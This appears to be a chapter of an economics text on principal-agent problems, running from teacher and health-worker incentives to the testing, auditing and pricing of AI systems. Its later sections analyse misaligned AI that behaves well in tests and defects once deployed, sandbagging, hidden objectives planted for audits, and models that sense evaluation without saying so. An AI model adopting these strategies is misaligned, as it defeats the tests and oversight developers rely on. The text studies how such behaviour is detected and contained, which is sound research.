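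The researchers measured motive before the second assignment and before any results existed. They gave each recruit 2,000 francs, a little under $3, and asked how much of it to spend on notebooks and pens for pupils at the school. This is a version of the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum with someone who has no say. Recruits who had applied for performance pay gave 10 percentage points less than those who had applied for a fixed wage, a large gap given that recruits gave about a quarter of the money on average. The two groups did about equally well on a test of subject knowledge.

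Yet the pupils of the less generous group learned about as much. The estimated effect of sorting on learning was 0.01 standard deviations over two years (95 percent confidence interval −0.04 to 0.08) and 0.04 in the second year, neither distinguishable from zero. The effort effect was clearer, at 0.11 standard deviations over both years and 0.16 in the second. Teachers working under performance pay were also present 8 percentage points more often.

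Even in schools that paid a fixed wage, the less generous teachers, who had applied for performance pay, did no worse on average than the others, though the estimate for those schools is less precise. This suggests that they did not do well only because they were paid for results.

Performance pay did not noticeably change who stayed, either. About 80 percent of recruits remained in their schools at the start of the second year under both contracts, and Leaver and colleagues found no significant evidence that performance pay drove out more generous recruits. Teachers had not yet learned who had won the first year's awards, so their retention reveals little about how losing might affect them. When the remaining recruits played the game again after two years, those on performance pay gave 4 percentage points less than those on a fixed wage. That difference is only weakly significant, but it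 raises the possibility that the contract changed people's generosity as well as attracting less generous people.

The bonus formula included every teaching practice the researchers recorded. The experiment therefore gives good evidence about rewarded work, but much less about how these teachers treated pupils in ways that nobody scored.

### When the ablest applicants care most

Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, studied how career prospects, rather than pay for results, affect who applies for a job. In 2010, Zambia's government created a new post for health workers who would visit households in remote areas. The researchers randomly assigned half of 48 districts recruitment posters that promised a chance to "boost your career" and the other half posters about serving the community. Everyone hired trained together for a year and learned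 of the same prospects. By the end, the two groups rated the job's benefits alike, so later differences in their work probably came from who had applied.

The researchers questioned 1,585 candidates on the day of their interviews. To measure prosociality, they asked whether candidates expected to stay in the community, and had them choose among pictures of two circles, labeled "self" and "community", that overlapped to different degrees. Candidates answered before anyone had started the job, but those who wanted it had some reason to exaggerate their prosociality.

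| Average trait | Career poster | Community poster |
|---|---|---|
| Exam score, all interviewed | 24.8 | 23.3 |
| Exam score, chosen for the job | 27.2 | 25.6 |
| Aims for a higher rank, all interviewed | 25% | 19% |
| Aims for a higher rank, chosen for the job | 36% | 25% |
| Prosociality, all interviewed | 2.34 | 2.51 |
| Prosociality, chosen for the job | 2.55 | 2.55 |

The career poster attracted more able and more ambitious candidates. They also seemed somewhat less prosocial, though this difference was not statistically significant, and it disappeared among the candidates the local hiring panels chose. The panels gave most weight to exam results. If they had picked at random from the same candidates, the people they chose in the career districts would typically have been slightly less prosocial than those chosen in the other districts.

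Ashraf and colleagues explain this by what able people give up to take the job. Suppose the post is worth 6 to anyone, plus between 0 and 5 depending on how much the person cares about the community. Someone who could get 7 elsewhere applies if her care adds more than 1, someone who could get 10 applies only if it adds more than 4, and nobody who could get more than 11 applies. If better career prospects raise the base value from 6 to 8, people who could get 10 elsewhere apply if their care adds more than 2, so applicants of that ability care less on average. But the post also attracts people who could get almost 13 elsewhere, and their care must add close to 5. With or without the career prospects, the most able applicants care the most, so an employer can hire them without accepting less prosocial workers.

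This argument, like the one about the clinic's weak bonus, depends on the assumption that care is the only reason to accept a job worth less than the alternatives. But a man like Pell might be very able and still apply despite the low pay if he expected to profit from the clinic's medicines or its patients' records.

Over 18 months, the Zambian recruits from the career districts each made 94 more household visits than the other recruits, or 29 percent more, in about the same hours. The share of young children who were underweight was 25 percent lower in districts where the career poster had run than in the other districts. The traits the researchers measured accounted for less than half of the difference in visits, so the posters also attracted people who differed in ways that the exams and questionnaires did not detect.

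Sorting did harm results in Uganda. In *Financial Incentives as Signals*, Deserranno (2019) varied what 4,863 potential applicants knew about likely earnings in a new health promoter job, which combined giving health advice with selling. Higher expected earnings attracted 36 percent more applicants and made vacancies more likely to be filled. But people took the higher earnings as a sign that the job did less for the community, and those with the strongest social preferences were less likely to apply. Deserranno found that such people stayed longer and performed better once hired. She measured their preferences separately from their work, and Leaver and colleagues cite her study to support using the dictator game to measure such preferences.

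The number of applicants may help explain why Uganda and Zambia had different results. Zambia's panels had more than seven applications for each post and could pick the most able candidates. In Uganda, higher earnings helped fill posts that might have stayed empty, which suggests recruiters had less choice. The offers also differed. The Zambian poster promised advancement in a public service, while in Uganda the promise of more money made the work look less useful.

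Other evidence is also mixed. Ashraf and colleagues cite an experiment in Mexico in which higher government salaries attracted better-qualified applicants with the same social preferences. *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, by Voors, Humphreys and colleagues, found that financial incentives and community monitoring mattered for public services in Sierra Leone but recruitment changed little.

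### Selecting for results and selecting for greed

The Rwandan teachers who gave less to pupils had chosen a contract, but nobody had yet selected them for their results. Selecting people for their results can have a quite different effect on motives.

In the clinic example, suppose every worker is on the same $30,000 bonus. Workers who want only money succeed 30 percent of the time, while mission-driven workers, who also value success at $20,000, try harder and succeed 50 percent of the time. If the workforce starts evenly divided and the clinic keeps only the workers who succeed, the mission-driven share rises from one-half to five-eighths.

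Stronger incentive pay can reverse this when people differ in how much they value money. In the earlier example, one worker had care of 5 and a taste for reward of 4, and the other had care of 1 and a taste for reward of 8. They put in equal effort when the incentive strength was 1. An employer who keeps the better performer will keep the worker who cares more about the work if the incentive strength is below 1, and the other worker if it is above 1. Someone who knows only that the employer selects on results can't tell which worker she will keep.

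Even the colleague wants only the pay his employer offers for the work she asked for, while Pell also wanted the gate code, so the colleague isn't greedy in the way that worries the homeowner. Similarly, the Rwandan recruits who kept most of the 2,000 francs had the researchers' permission to do so.

Ashraf and colleagues obtained some evidence about honesty. The Zambian health workers reported their own visits by text message, so an ambitious worker could have invented visits to look good. The researchers compared the messages with health-post records, which the workers helped to compile, and with households' accounts of the visits. In both comparisons, the reports of workers recruited with the career poster matched at least as well as other workers' reports.

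## Agents who know they are being judged, and tests that separate them

Zambia's health workers had good reason to report their visits honestly if they expected someone to check, so their accurate reports are weaker evidence of how they would behave if nobody did. Economists say that agents with different motives pool when they behave alike and separate when they behave differently. An agent who knows how the principal will judge him can pool on purpose, and he may keep it up for a long time if the reward for passing is large enough.

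### Waiting for the larger job

Suppose the homeowner has two jobs to offer. During the first, the contractor orders materials on an account in her name. During the second, she may leave him the keys to the house for a month. Novak does both jobs honestly. Pell could steal $5,000 through the account, but the homeowner would see the charge on the bill and never hire him again. If he waits and gets the keys, he can steal $50,000.

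Let δ be what a dollar from the second job is worth to him today, so that a patient contractor has a δ close to one. If a clean first job is sure to earn him the keys, he behaves well whenever

δ × 50,000 > 5,000

which means whenever δ is above 0.1. Only a very impatient man would take the money at once. If the second job offered him $6,000, he would wait only if δ were above 0.83, and if it offered less than $5,000 he would never wait.

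With the large prize, Pell and Novak pool, meaning both leave a clean account, and the owner's suspicion stays at 10 percent. With a prize under $5,000 they separate, so a clean account proves that she hired Novak. The first job is therefore most informative when the second is hardly worth waiting for, which is also when she has the least use for the information. She could raise the contractor's responsibilities in small steps, but a patient contractor will consider everything he could gain from the later steps, including the last.

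So far we have assumed that the owner hands over the keys after any clean first job. As in the earlier example, this is unwise if her suspicion is above 2 percent. But if she always refused, Pell would have nothing to wait for and would take the $5,000. A clean account would then prove honesty, and she should hand over the keys after all.

Their choices are consistent only if both choose partly at random. About 18 percent of contractors like Pell keep a clean account, which lowers her suspicion after a clean first job to exactly 2 percent. She then leaves the keys one time in nine. With δ at 0.9, waiting is worth 0.9 × 50,000 / 9, or $5,000, the same as taking the money now. A clean account is now evidence that a contractor isn't acquisitive, because most acquisitive contractors take the money on the first job. They do so only because she rarely leaves anyone the keys.

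### Working to look able

Agents with no hidden aims also try to influence how others judge them. The economist Eugene Fama argued in 1980 that managers would work hard without a bonus because they care about their reputations. Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, built a model to check this. A manager's output in year t is

yₜ = η + aₜ + εₜ

where η is his talent, aₜ his effort and εₜ noise. Nobody knows his talent at first, including the manager. Employers pay him in advance whatever they expect him to produce that year. They cannot see his effort, but they can work out how much he will choose to make. They subtract that amount from his output and treat the rest as evidence of talent.

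Suppose the manager's career lasts two years, talent and noise have equal variance, effort a costs him a²/2, and he values a dollar next year at 90 cents. After the first year, employers give his result and their earlier estimate equal weight. One more unit of effort in the first year therefore raises his second-year wage by half a unit, which is worth 0.45 to him, so he chooses an effort of 0.45. Employers expect this effort and subtract it from his result, so on average they judge his talent correctly. He still works because, if he made no effort, they would subtract 0.45 anyway, mistake his idleness for a lack of talent, and pay him 0.225 less in the second year.

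The efficient effort in this example is 1, where the cost of a little more effort equals the value of what it produces. In an endless career, the manager starts at 1.56 because his early results affect every later wage. His effort falls to 0.80 in the fifth year and 0.32 in the twentieth, as employers become surer of his talent and give each new result less weight. If his talent keeps changing at random, employers never stop learning about it, and his effort settles at a constant level. This level is efficient if he values the future as much as the present, and too low otherwise. Heinsalu's *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (2018) corrected some mathematical errors without changing the qualitative results.

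Employers can subtract the right amount of effort only because Holmstrom assumed that everyone knows the manager's preferences. Suppose some managers value next year's dollar at 90 cents and others at 50 cents. In a two-year career, the patient managers choose an effort of 0.45 and the impatient ones 0.25. Employers who subtract the average, 0.35, will overestimate the patient managers' talent. They would also overestimate the talent of a manager like Pell, who works harder to get the later post because of what he can take from it.

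In *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999) extended the model to officials with several tasks and found that adding tasks reduces total effort. If the same talent shows in every task, each result adds less to what employers already know from the others. Given the variances above, a result has a weight of one-half with one task, one-third with two and one-quarter with three, so an hour spent on any one task does less for the official's reputation. Vague missions also weaken the incentive, because employers who don't know which task an official concentrated on can infer less about his talent from the results.

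### Contracts for honest and dishonest agents

A principal might hope to separate honest agents from opportunists by offering a choice of contracts. Alger and Renault (2006), in *Screening Ethics When Honest Agents Care about Fairness*, studied an agent who knows whether a job will be easy or hard, but the principal does not. An opportunist will call an easy job hard unless admitting the truth pays at least as well. The principal therefore has to leave him an agency rent, a gain beyond the least he would accept.

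If honest agents tell the truth about the job under any contract, the principal can pay this rent only to opportunists. But some honest agents may tell the truth only under a contract they consider fair. Alger and Renault found that no menu of contracts can separate these agents from opportunists. If opportunists are common, the principal should offer the contract she would use if everyone were dishonest. If they are rare, she should treat everyone as honest and accept that some will cheat her. Even a successful menu would sort agents only by whether they lie about the job, so a contractor who is truthful about a rotten beam might still misuse the keys.

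### Tests that look like the real task

Unlike a homeowner hiring a contractor, a developer can copy an AI system, put the copies through simulated jobs, and prevent each copy from remembering the others. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) asked what a principal can achieve this way if she can neither punish the system nor restrict what it does once it has the real job.

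In their model, the system is either aligned or misaligned, and each time it acts, it takes a good or a bad action. On the job, the principal gains G from a good action and loses 1 from a bad one. A misaligned system gains R from the bad action and loses 1 from the good one. If the principal doesn't deploy the system, everyone gets zero. An aligned system always takes the good action, in tests and on the job.

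A test that the system recognizes can't separate aligned systems from misaligned ones, because both pass it. Like Pell waiting for the keys, the misaligned system waits until the real job to take the bad action.

Now suppose that the system can't tell a test from the real job and can't remember earlier tests. It then has to take the good action with the same probability, p, every time. If the principal runs N tests and deploys only after a perfect record, a misaligned system expects

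pᴺ × [R − (R + 1)p]

The first factor is the chance of passing every test, and the second is what the job is worth to it. If it always takes the bad action, it never gets the job. If it always takes the good action, it gets a job that it would rather not have. Its best choice lies in between:

p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1)

The table gives the results when R is 1 and the principal starts with a 10 percent suspicion that the system is misaligned:

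| Number of tests | Chance that a misaligned system takes the good action | Chance that it passes every test | Suspicion after a perfect record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 33% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 42% | 1.3% | 0.14% |
| 10 | 45% | 0.04% | 0.004% |

Chen and colleagues distinguish two effects. Screening means misaligned systems fail tests, so the principal can reject them. Disciplining means a misaligned system sometimes takes the good action even on the real job, because the job might be a test. More tests strengthen both effects. The chance that a misaligned system takes the good action rises, but never above R/(R + 1), here 50 percent, because beyond that point the job would be a loss to the system. A misaligned system is therefore very unlikely to build up a long perfect record.

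This depends on aligned systems never making mistakes. An aligned system that failed 1 percent of tests by mistake would have only a 37 percent chance of passing a hundred in a row. A developer would have to tolerate some failures, and would then need more tests to tell bad motives from ordinary errors.

### Screening, disciplining and promises

Whether the principal should reject misaligned systems or deploy them depends on the stakes. She gains from deploying one if it takes the good action more than 1/(G + 1) of the time, but the system will take it at most R/(R + 1) of the time. If G is 0.5 and R is 1, she needs the good action 67 percent of the time and can get it at most 50 percent of the time, so she does best to screen out misaligned systems.

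If G is 2 and R is 3, she needs a misaligned system to take the good action only 33 percent of the time, and she can get it to do so up to 75 percent of the time. She can then run many tests and promise to deploy any system whose share of good actions is at least a cutoff just below 75 percent. A misaligned system will barely clear the cutoff and be deployed, and it will be worth 0.75 × 2 − 0.25, or 1.25, to her on average. If she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a system is misaligned, she expects 1.925, compared with 1.8 if she could identify and reject every misaligned system. She can tell from the test records which systems are misaligned, since aligned ones take the good action every time, but she does better by deploying both kinds.

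She has to be bound by her promise for this to work. If a misaligned system behaved well 75 percent of the time, she would want to deploy it whatever its test score, and it would then have no reason to behave well. Without a binding promise, it takes the good action only a third of the time, which makes deploying it worth nothing to her, and her payoff returns to 1.8. In this example she needs only one test. She deploys after a good action, and she also deploys after 1 in 13 bad ones, which is just often enough to keep a misaligned system taking the good action a third of the time.

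Screening doesn't require a promise if there are enough tests. Suppose G is 0.5, R is 1, and she starts 90 percent sure that the system is misaligned. She would expect to lose by deploying it untested, break even after a perfect record on two tests, and gain after a perfect record on three or more.

She could instead let the system keep its memory and hide only the number of tests. For example, she might draw a number from 0 to 9, run that many tests and deploy after a perfect record. A misaligned system with R equal to 1 takes the bad action at the first opportunity, so she catches it nine times out of ten. But if she draws zero, the plan requires her to deploy an untested system that will certainly misbehave if it is misaligned, and a suspicious principal would break the plan. Chen and colleagues proved that if the principal cannot commit to a plan, testing a system that remembers its tests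 does no better than acting on her initial suspicion.

The system might also see clues about whether a task is real. Screening still works, given enough tests, if every clue it could see on the real job also appears in tests with some minimum probability. A misaligned system must often take the bad action after at least one of these clues, since otherwise the job would be a loss to it, and that clue will appear many times over enough tests. Models can sometimes recognize tests, but they would have to recognize nearly all of them to defeat this method. If one test in a hundred looks real, a thousand tests include about ten useful ones.

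Chen and colleagues also assume that a misaligned system would rather never get the job than do it well. Pell doesn't fit this assumption, because he is happy to collect the fee for an honest job. When a misaligned system gains something even from the good action, enough tests will make it take that action every time. If it gains 3 from the bad action and 1 from the good one, two tests are enough. The principal gets perfect work but learns nothing about the system's motive, because it passes every test and does the job well, as an aligned system would.

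For this to work, the developer must simulate the task convincingly and judge the result of each test correctly. A mathematical proof is easy to check, but a year of running a business is hard to simulate, and its results are hard to judge. The simulated task must also have no effects that the system cares about.

### Limiting what an unknown system can affect

A principal who can't tell which kind of system she has can still limit how much depends on it. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) consider a hospital that uses an AI system to help decide which patients get a risky treatment. Suppose 30 percent of patients need it. The hospital's payoff is 1 for treating a patient who needs it and −1 for treating anyone else. The hospital gives the system a new fact about each patient, such as the pattern of their irregular heartbeats, and asks how this fact relates to the need for treatment.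 The hospital can check the answer only against the overall rate of 30 percent, which it already knows.

If the new fact singles out 10 percent of patients, the system can persuade the hospital to treat those patients and no others. The hospital treats a group only if at least half of it needs treatment, and half of the remaining 90 percent would be 45 percent of all patients, which is above the known rate. The hospital's result ranges from a gain of 0.1 per patient in the population, if all the treated patients need treatment, to a loss of 0.1, if none do.

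A fact that singles out 30 percent of patients raises both the possible gain and the possible loss to 0.3. Because they rise together, a hospital that weights them by the probability that the system is aligned or misaligned should provide such a fact if alignment is more likely, and otherwise provide no new information. A hospital that can't accept mistreating more than 10 percent of patients should not provide a fact that singles out more than 10 percent.

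A misaligned system has more room to lie when the known rate is closer to one-half. Suppose 40 percent of patients need treatment and the new fact divides patients into groups of 40 and 60 percent. Even if everyone who needs treatment is in the smaller group, the system can report that two-thirds of the larger group need it, which is consistent with the known rate. The hospital then treats 60 percent of its patients, none of whom need it. The hospital should now provide this fact only if the chance of misalignment is below one-third. Between one-third and one-half, it should provide a fact that singles out just under 20 percent of patients, and above one-half it should provide nothing.

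These thresholds are far higher than the 2 percent at which the homeowner should refuse to leave her keys, because here a mistake does no more harm than a success does good. The hospital doesn't learn which kind of system it has, since a lie that fits the known rate looks the same as the truth. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reaches the related conclusion that a principal needs a system to be almost perfectly aligned before she lets it make every kind of decision. Letting it make particular kinds of decision can be sensible even when its values differ from hers, if it is accurate enough or can do more than she can.

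### What a system can hide but not fake

Tests reveal more when some agents can't imitate others. A capable AI system can do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, but a weak one can't do well. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) used this asymmetry to work out when a test of ability also reveals an agent's preferences.

A hypothetical purchasing system illustrates the argument. The right amount to spend on each purchase is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. The system knows the right amount but prefers to spend more, by $100 in one version and by $300 in the other. The developer can't tell which version she has and can only cap the amount spent on each purchase. If she knew, she would set the cap at $900 for the first version and $700 for the second.

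If the less biased version is also the more capable, it can get the higher cap by passing a test that the other version can't pass. The developer then does as well as if she had known the bias from the start. If the more biased version is the more capable, it would fail the test on purpose to get the cap meant for the other, so the developer can do no better than set one cap for both.

The same is true when both versions are equally capable, because either can then imitate the other. If the two versions are equally likely, the best single cap is about $776, whatever the system reports about itself. Bergemann and colleagues proved that under these conditions no menu of limits does better than one common cap, provided that no bias is larger than the cap. A developer therefore needs to know whether capability and bias rise together before she can treat a high test score as a good sign about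 a system's aims, and she can't learn this from the test itself.

The developer may have another option when several systems know about each other. If systems with different preferences also hold different beliefs about the others, she can ask each system to predict the others and reward accuracy. Bergemann and colleagues showed that she can then get every system to report its own preferences honestly. They treat this as a benchmark because it requires that she can make the rewards as large as she likes and that each system's beliefs are distinctive enough to identify it.

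### Searching a model for its objective

A developer can also examine a system's training data and internal activity, which may be harder for the system to control than its answers. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested this at the AI company Anthropic by planting an objective in a language model and asking four teams to find it. The researchers taught the model about flaws in the reward models that developers use to score answers, then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model began to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, including things its training had not rewarded.

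The teams did not know what the objective was or how the researchers had trained the model. Three of the four teams found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, provoking the model with unusual prompts, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, did not find the objective.

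One failure is weak evidence about conversation as a method, but it fits the theory, since a model that behaves well in most conversations reveals little about its objective. The successful teams were also helped by training data that included documents describing the flaws, which auditors may not have when an objective emerges by accident. And the researchers could tell which teams were right because they had planted the objective themselves, whereas nobody can check auditors' answers this way for an ordinary model.

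*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a similar contest over hidden ability. One team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Training the underperforming models on a single correct example brought out their full ability. But it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding ability.

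Newer tools try to translate a model's internal activity directly into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a written description. The other tries to rebuild the numbers from the description. Training rewards both when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals.

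AI agents with this tool did better than agents without it on a benchmark that required them to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, and they could succeed even without the training data. The researchers also used the tool to audit Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

The descriptions also come from training on a measured result. The reward depends on how well the numbers can be rebuilt, not on whether the description is true, so the measure could be distorted in the sense discussed earlier. The researchers found that the descriptions still became more informative during training, and they used other methods to check the tool's findings about Claude.

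Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain completely how the company's models work internally. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3 that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) had described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One of Lindsey's reasons was that developers may soon learn less from reading what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

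Lindsey says that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that translating its internal activity into text is easier. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor deployed models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defense.

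## How far the theory fits AI developers and their customers

For now, developers and customers judge AI systems mostly by results. A company that builds an AI system to answer support questions, for example, might count the conversations the system resolves. It could use that count to train the system, choose among finished versions, and bill the businesses that use it. Different parts of the theory apply to each use.

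### Training, choosing and paying

In training, the model works through many conversations, and software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring behavior more likely. This changes the model itself, and the change remains after the scoring stops. The score therefore differs from an incentive like the contractor's bonus, which doesn't change his tastes. If the homeowner drops the bonus, he goes back to his old pace.

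Much of the one-task model has no counterpart in AI training. The company does not have to persuade the AI to take the job, so nothing corresponds to the fixed sum β, and it owes the AI no premium for bearing bad luck. Distortion matters just as much, because training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. But the basic hidden-action model assumes the agent's preferences are known, whereas training produces the AI's preferences, and the company has to find out afterward what they are.

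Suppose the company then compares five finished versions and releases the one with the highest resolution rate. Because the comparison doesn't change the versions, this is a problem of hidden type, and the earlier analysis of likelihood ratios, pooling and tests applies. The theory of sorting carries over only in part. Some of Safelite's installers left when the pay scheme changed, but models neither apply for jobs nor quit, so the people choosing among them do all the sorting. Those people include customers. Executives told Axios that they increasingly send everyday tasks to the cheapest model that can do them (*OpenAI's CFO pitches a new way to measure AI's value*, 2026).

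When a business pays an AI company for resolved conversations, the company receives the money and the model receives none of it. The agent is therefore the company. It has costs, can turn down work and can be taken to court, so the ordinary theory fits it well. The company's hidden actions include choosing which model to run, how much computing to use on each question and how readily to pass a conversation to a person.

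The company is also the principal of its own model, so a customer's payments affect the model only through what the company does in response. If a customer doubled the price per resolution, the model would answer questions as before until the company retrained it, replaced it or gave it more computing time.

Other parties may also influence the model. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms or advertisers whose interests an AI agent may serve while it appears to work only for its user. A customer who has negotiated a good contract with one vendor may not know that these parties exist.

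### Paying only when the AI works

OpenAI has begun letting some major customers pay only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a support request, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* (2026). The August 30 report cited one source familiar with the matter, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Performs* noted. OpenAI had not announced the option, and TNW's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works* noted that nobody outside the deals knew the customers, prices or terms.

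Smaller vendors were the first to adopt outcome-based pricing, mostly in customer support, where a finished job is fairly easy to define. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing*, cite a survey in which 23 percent of companies building AI products used it, up from 18 percent six months earlier. In a May survey that TNW cites, 43 percent of buyers preferred to pay by usage and 27 percent by outcome.

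Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, has tried several ways of charging for its AI agents. It first charged $2 for each conversation, whether or not the agent resolved anything, and later about 10 cents for each action, including actions that failed. It now also offers large customers custom contracts based on added revenue or reduced costs, according to Dong Jing (2026), in a Chinese-language Wallstreetcn article summarizing reporting by The Information. Marc Benioff, the chief executive, said he would like to charge $2 because the software had earned the customer $20 or $40. In the one-task model, that price corresponds to an α of 0.05 to 0.10.

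Revenue is closer to what a business wants than a count of conversations, but it is noisier. Dong quotes the payments company Stripe, which warns that a rise in sales may come from a product change, a marketing campaign or the season, and that customers may dispute who deserves the credit. Paying for revenue can also distort behavior. Sears mechanics, for example, sold customers unnecessary repairs when they were paid on commission.

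Paying by outcome moves the cost of failure from the customer to the vendor. Most AI companies bill by the token, a short piece of text, so customers pay for failed attempts too. A vendor that charges only for successes has to set a price that also covers its failures. If each attempt costs 40 cents and 40 percent succeed, it must charge $1 per success to break even. Rike and Buchanan report that when Intercom, a customer-support company, set a price of $0.99 per resolution, it expected each one to cost $1.21. It lost money on every resolution at first but later became profitable.

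In the one-task model, an agent who doesn't mind risk should have strong incentives. A vendor that handles millions of conversations comes close to being such an agent, because luck tends to average out across them. But Hadfield and Koh (2025) observe in *An Economy of AI Agents* that copies of one AI system may all make the same mistake, so a vendor's failures can happen together, and luck then averages out less than it would if they were independent.

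### What counts as a resolved conversation

Intercom now goes by the name of its AI agent, Fin, and Salesforce agreed in June to buy it for about $3.6 billion (Salesforce, 2026). The agent still costs $0.99 per resolved conversation. Fin's published definition counts a conversation as resolved if the person asking for help confirms that the last answer was satisfactory or leaves without asking for more. A person who doesn't reply within 24 hours of an answer is counted as having left.

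The company therefore earns the same 99 cents whether a person solved the problem, believed a wrong answer or gave up. Fin discloses that it bills for a frustrated customer who just leaves, unless the system detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a human.

This can mislead a buyer. In a hypothetical example, two versions of a support system each answer 1,000 people. The second makes more mistakes, but its answers sound more final, so fewer of the people it fails ask for more help.

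| | Careful version | Confident version |
|---|---|---|
| Problem solved | 600 | 550 |
| Not solved, asks for more help | 250 | 200 |
| Not solved, leaves | 150 | 250 |
| Billed as resolved | 750 | 800 |
| Total charge | $742.50 | $792.00 |
| Charge per problem solved | $1.24 | $1.44 |

The resolution rate rises from 75 to 80 percent while the share of problems solved falls from 60 to 55 percent. A vendor that selected versions by resolution rate would release the second version, and training on resolutions would push its model the same way, even if nobody at the company intended that result. The vendor has particular reason to watch this number because Salesforce recommends Fin's own model, Apex, saying its resolution rates beat those of the top commercially available models.

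The vendor charges 99 cents if a person stops replying after Fin gives an answer, but nothing if they stop replying after Fin asks a clarifying question. So with people who are likely to drop out early, the vendor earns more if Fin guesses what they meant and answers right away than if it asks first.

According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, the company's billing guide, a conversation can count as resolved even if the person asked for more help or for a human. This happens when the business has switched on a setting that collects information first, and the person goes quiet without supplying it. The measure goes up even though the person has probably got nothing.

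Intercom also charges for some conversations that Fin does not resolve. It now bills for "outcomes" rather than only resolutions, and these include a handoff to a human at the end of a procedure the business set up. This can be reasonable, since collecting the details of an insurance claim is useful work even if a person has to approve it. In sales, Intercom charges $9.99 when Fin judges that a potential buyer meets the business's criteria and $0.99 when it judges that they don't. Intercom therefore earns ten times as much if Fin accepts a borderline buyer, and the business's salespeople may then spend an hour on someone who doesn't meet the criteria.

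The definition has safeguards. The company cancels the charge if the person returns to the same conversation for more help, though the charge stands if they telephone instead or take their business elsewhere. It bills once per conversation, however many questions it answers, and does not charge for ordinary requests for a human. The business writes the sales criteria. It can also look up every conversation it paid for, so it could read a sample each month and estimate how many silent people got what they needed. Fin also wants its customers to renew, so it has a reason to solve problems that the bill does not capture.

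TNW reports that Zendesk, a competitor, bills only for resolutions that a language model confirms within 72 hours. This adds a second measure that can offset a fault in the first, like the audit for padding in the repair shop. An evaluator that sees only the transcript would catch an answer that ignores the question but miss a plausible one that failed when the person tried it.

### Do AI agents maximize money?

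A customer may also want to know which model did the work. A vendor summarizing medical records could send them to a cheaper model without telling the customer and keep the savings. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) treats this as a hidden-action problem and describes an experiment by Saig and colleagues on contracts meant to prevent such substitution. The vendor chose among three OpenAI models, and the customer could see the length of each answer for free or pay to compare it with a stronger model's answer.

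The best contract checked only the short answers. It paid 47 cents for a short answer that did well in the comparison and 3 cents for any long answer. The customer did 14 percent better than under a contract based on length alone. The vendor in the experiment could choose only the model, but a real vendor could also tell a cheap model to write long answers and collect 3 cents for each.

This work is about vendors, but Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen propose that economists assume the AI agent itself maximizes the user's payment minus the cost of doing the task. They acknowledge that this rests partly on conflating agents with the companies that provide them. They argue that vendors maximize profit and that the vendors' agents probably inherit the same trade-off between payment and cost, by design or through training.

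They cite as evidence a decline in the performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on complex engineering tasks. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, attributed the decline to two changes: the model began to decide for itself how long to think, and the default effort level was changed to medium. But people at Anthropic made both changes, so the episode is evidence of how a company weighs quality against cost and speed, and it would have looked the same whether or not the model cared about money.

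Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed in the Coming Labor Markets*, build the same assumption into a formal model. An agent of hidden type θ decides whether to accept a job and then takes a hidden action a. The job produces output Z(θ, a), which depends partly on luck, and the client can base payment p only on that output. The agent's payoff is

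p(Z(θ, a)) − c(θ, a)

where c is mainly the cost of computing. Over many jobs, the agent maximizes the discounted sum of these payoffs, including what it gains from a better reputation.

The theory describes an AI company well. It explains, for instance, why a vendor that bills by the token has reason to supply long answers, as Zhang and colleagues point out. It could also come to describe an AI system that managed its own budget and had been trained to make a profit. Even then, the training would show only that the system had learned to make a profit in the situations it met, which is compatible with many motives.

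### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

No definition of a resolved conversation can cover every case, and neither can a reward function. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) argued in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that contracts and reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons. A complete contract would set the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation. Real contracts have gaps because the people drafting them can't foresee everything, because detail takes effort, and because courts can't verify some of the facts that matter. Designers of reward functions also can't foresee everything and limit the effort they put into detail. Their equivalent of unverifiable facts is goals that nobody yet knows how to make a system learn. Both groups sometimes leave gaps on purpose, planning to fill them when they know more.

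The main example is a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. The room had no vase in it during training, but when the robot is put to use, someone has placed one in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward includes no penalty for doing so. A human worker paid by the box, under a contract that doesn't mention vases either, walks around it.

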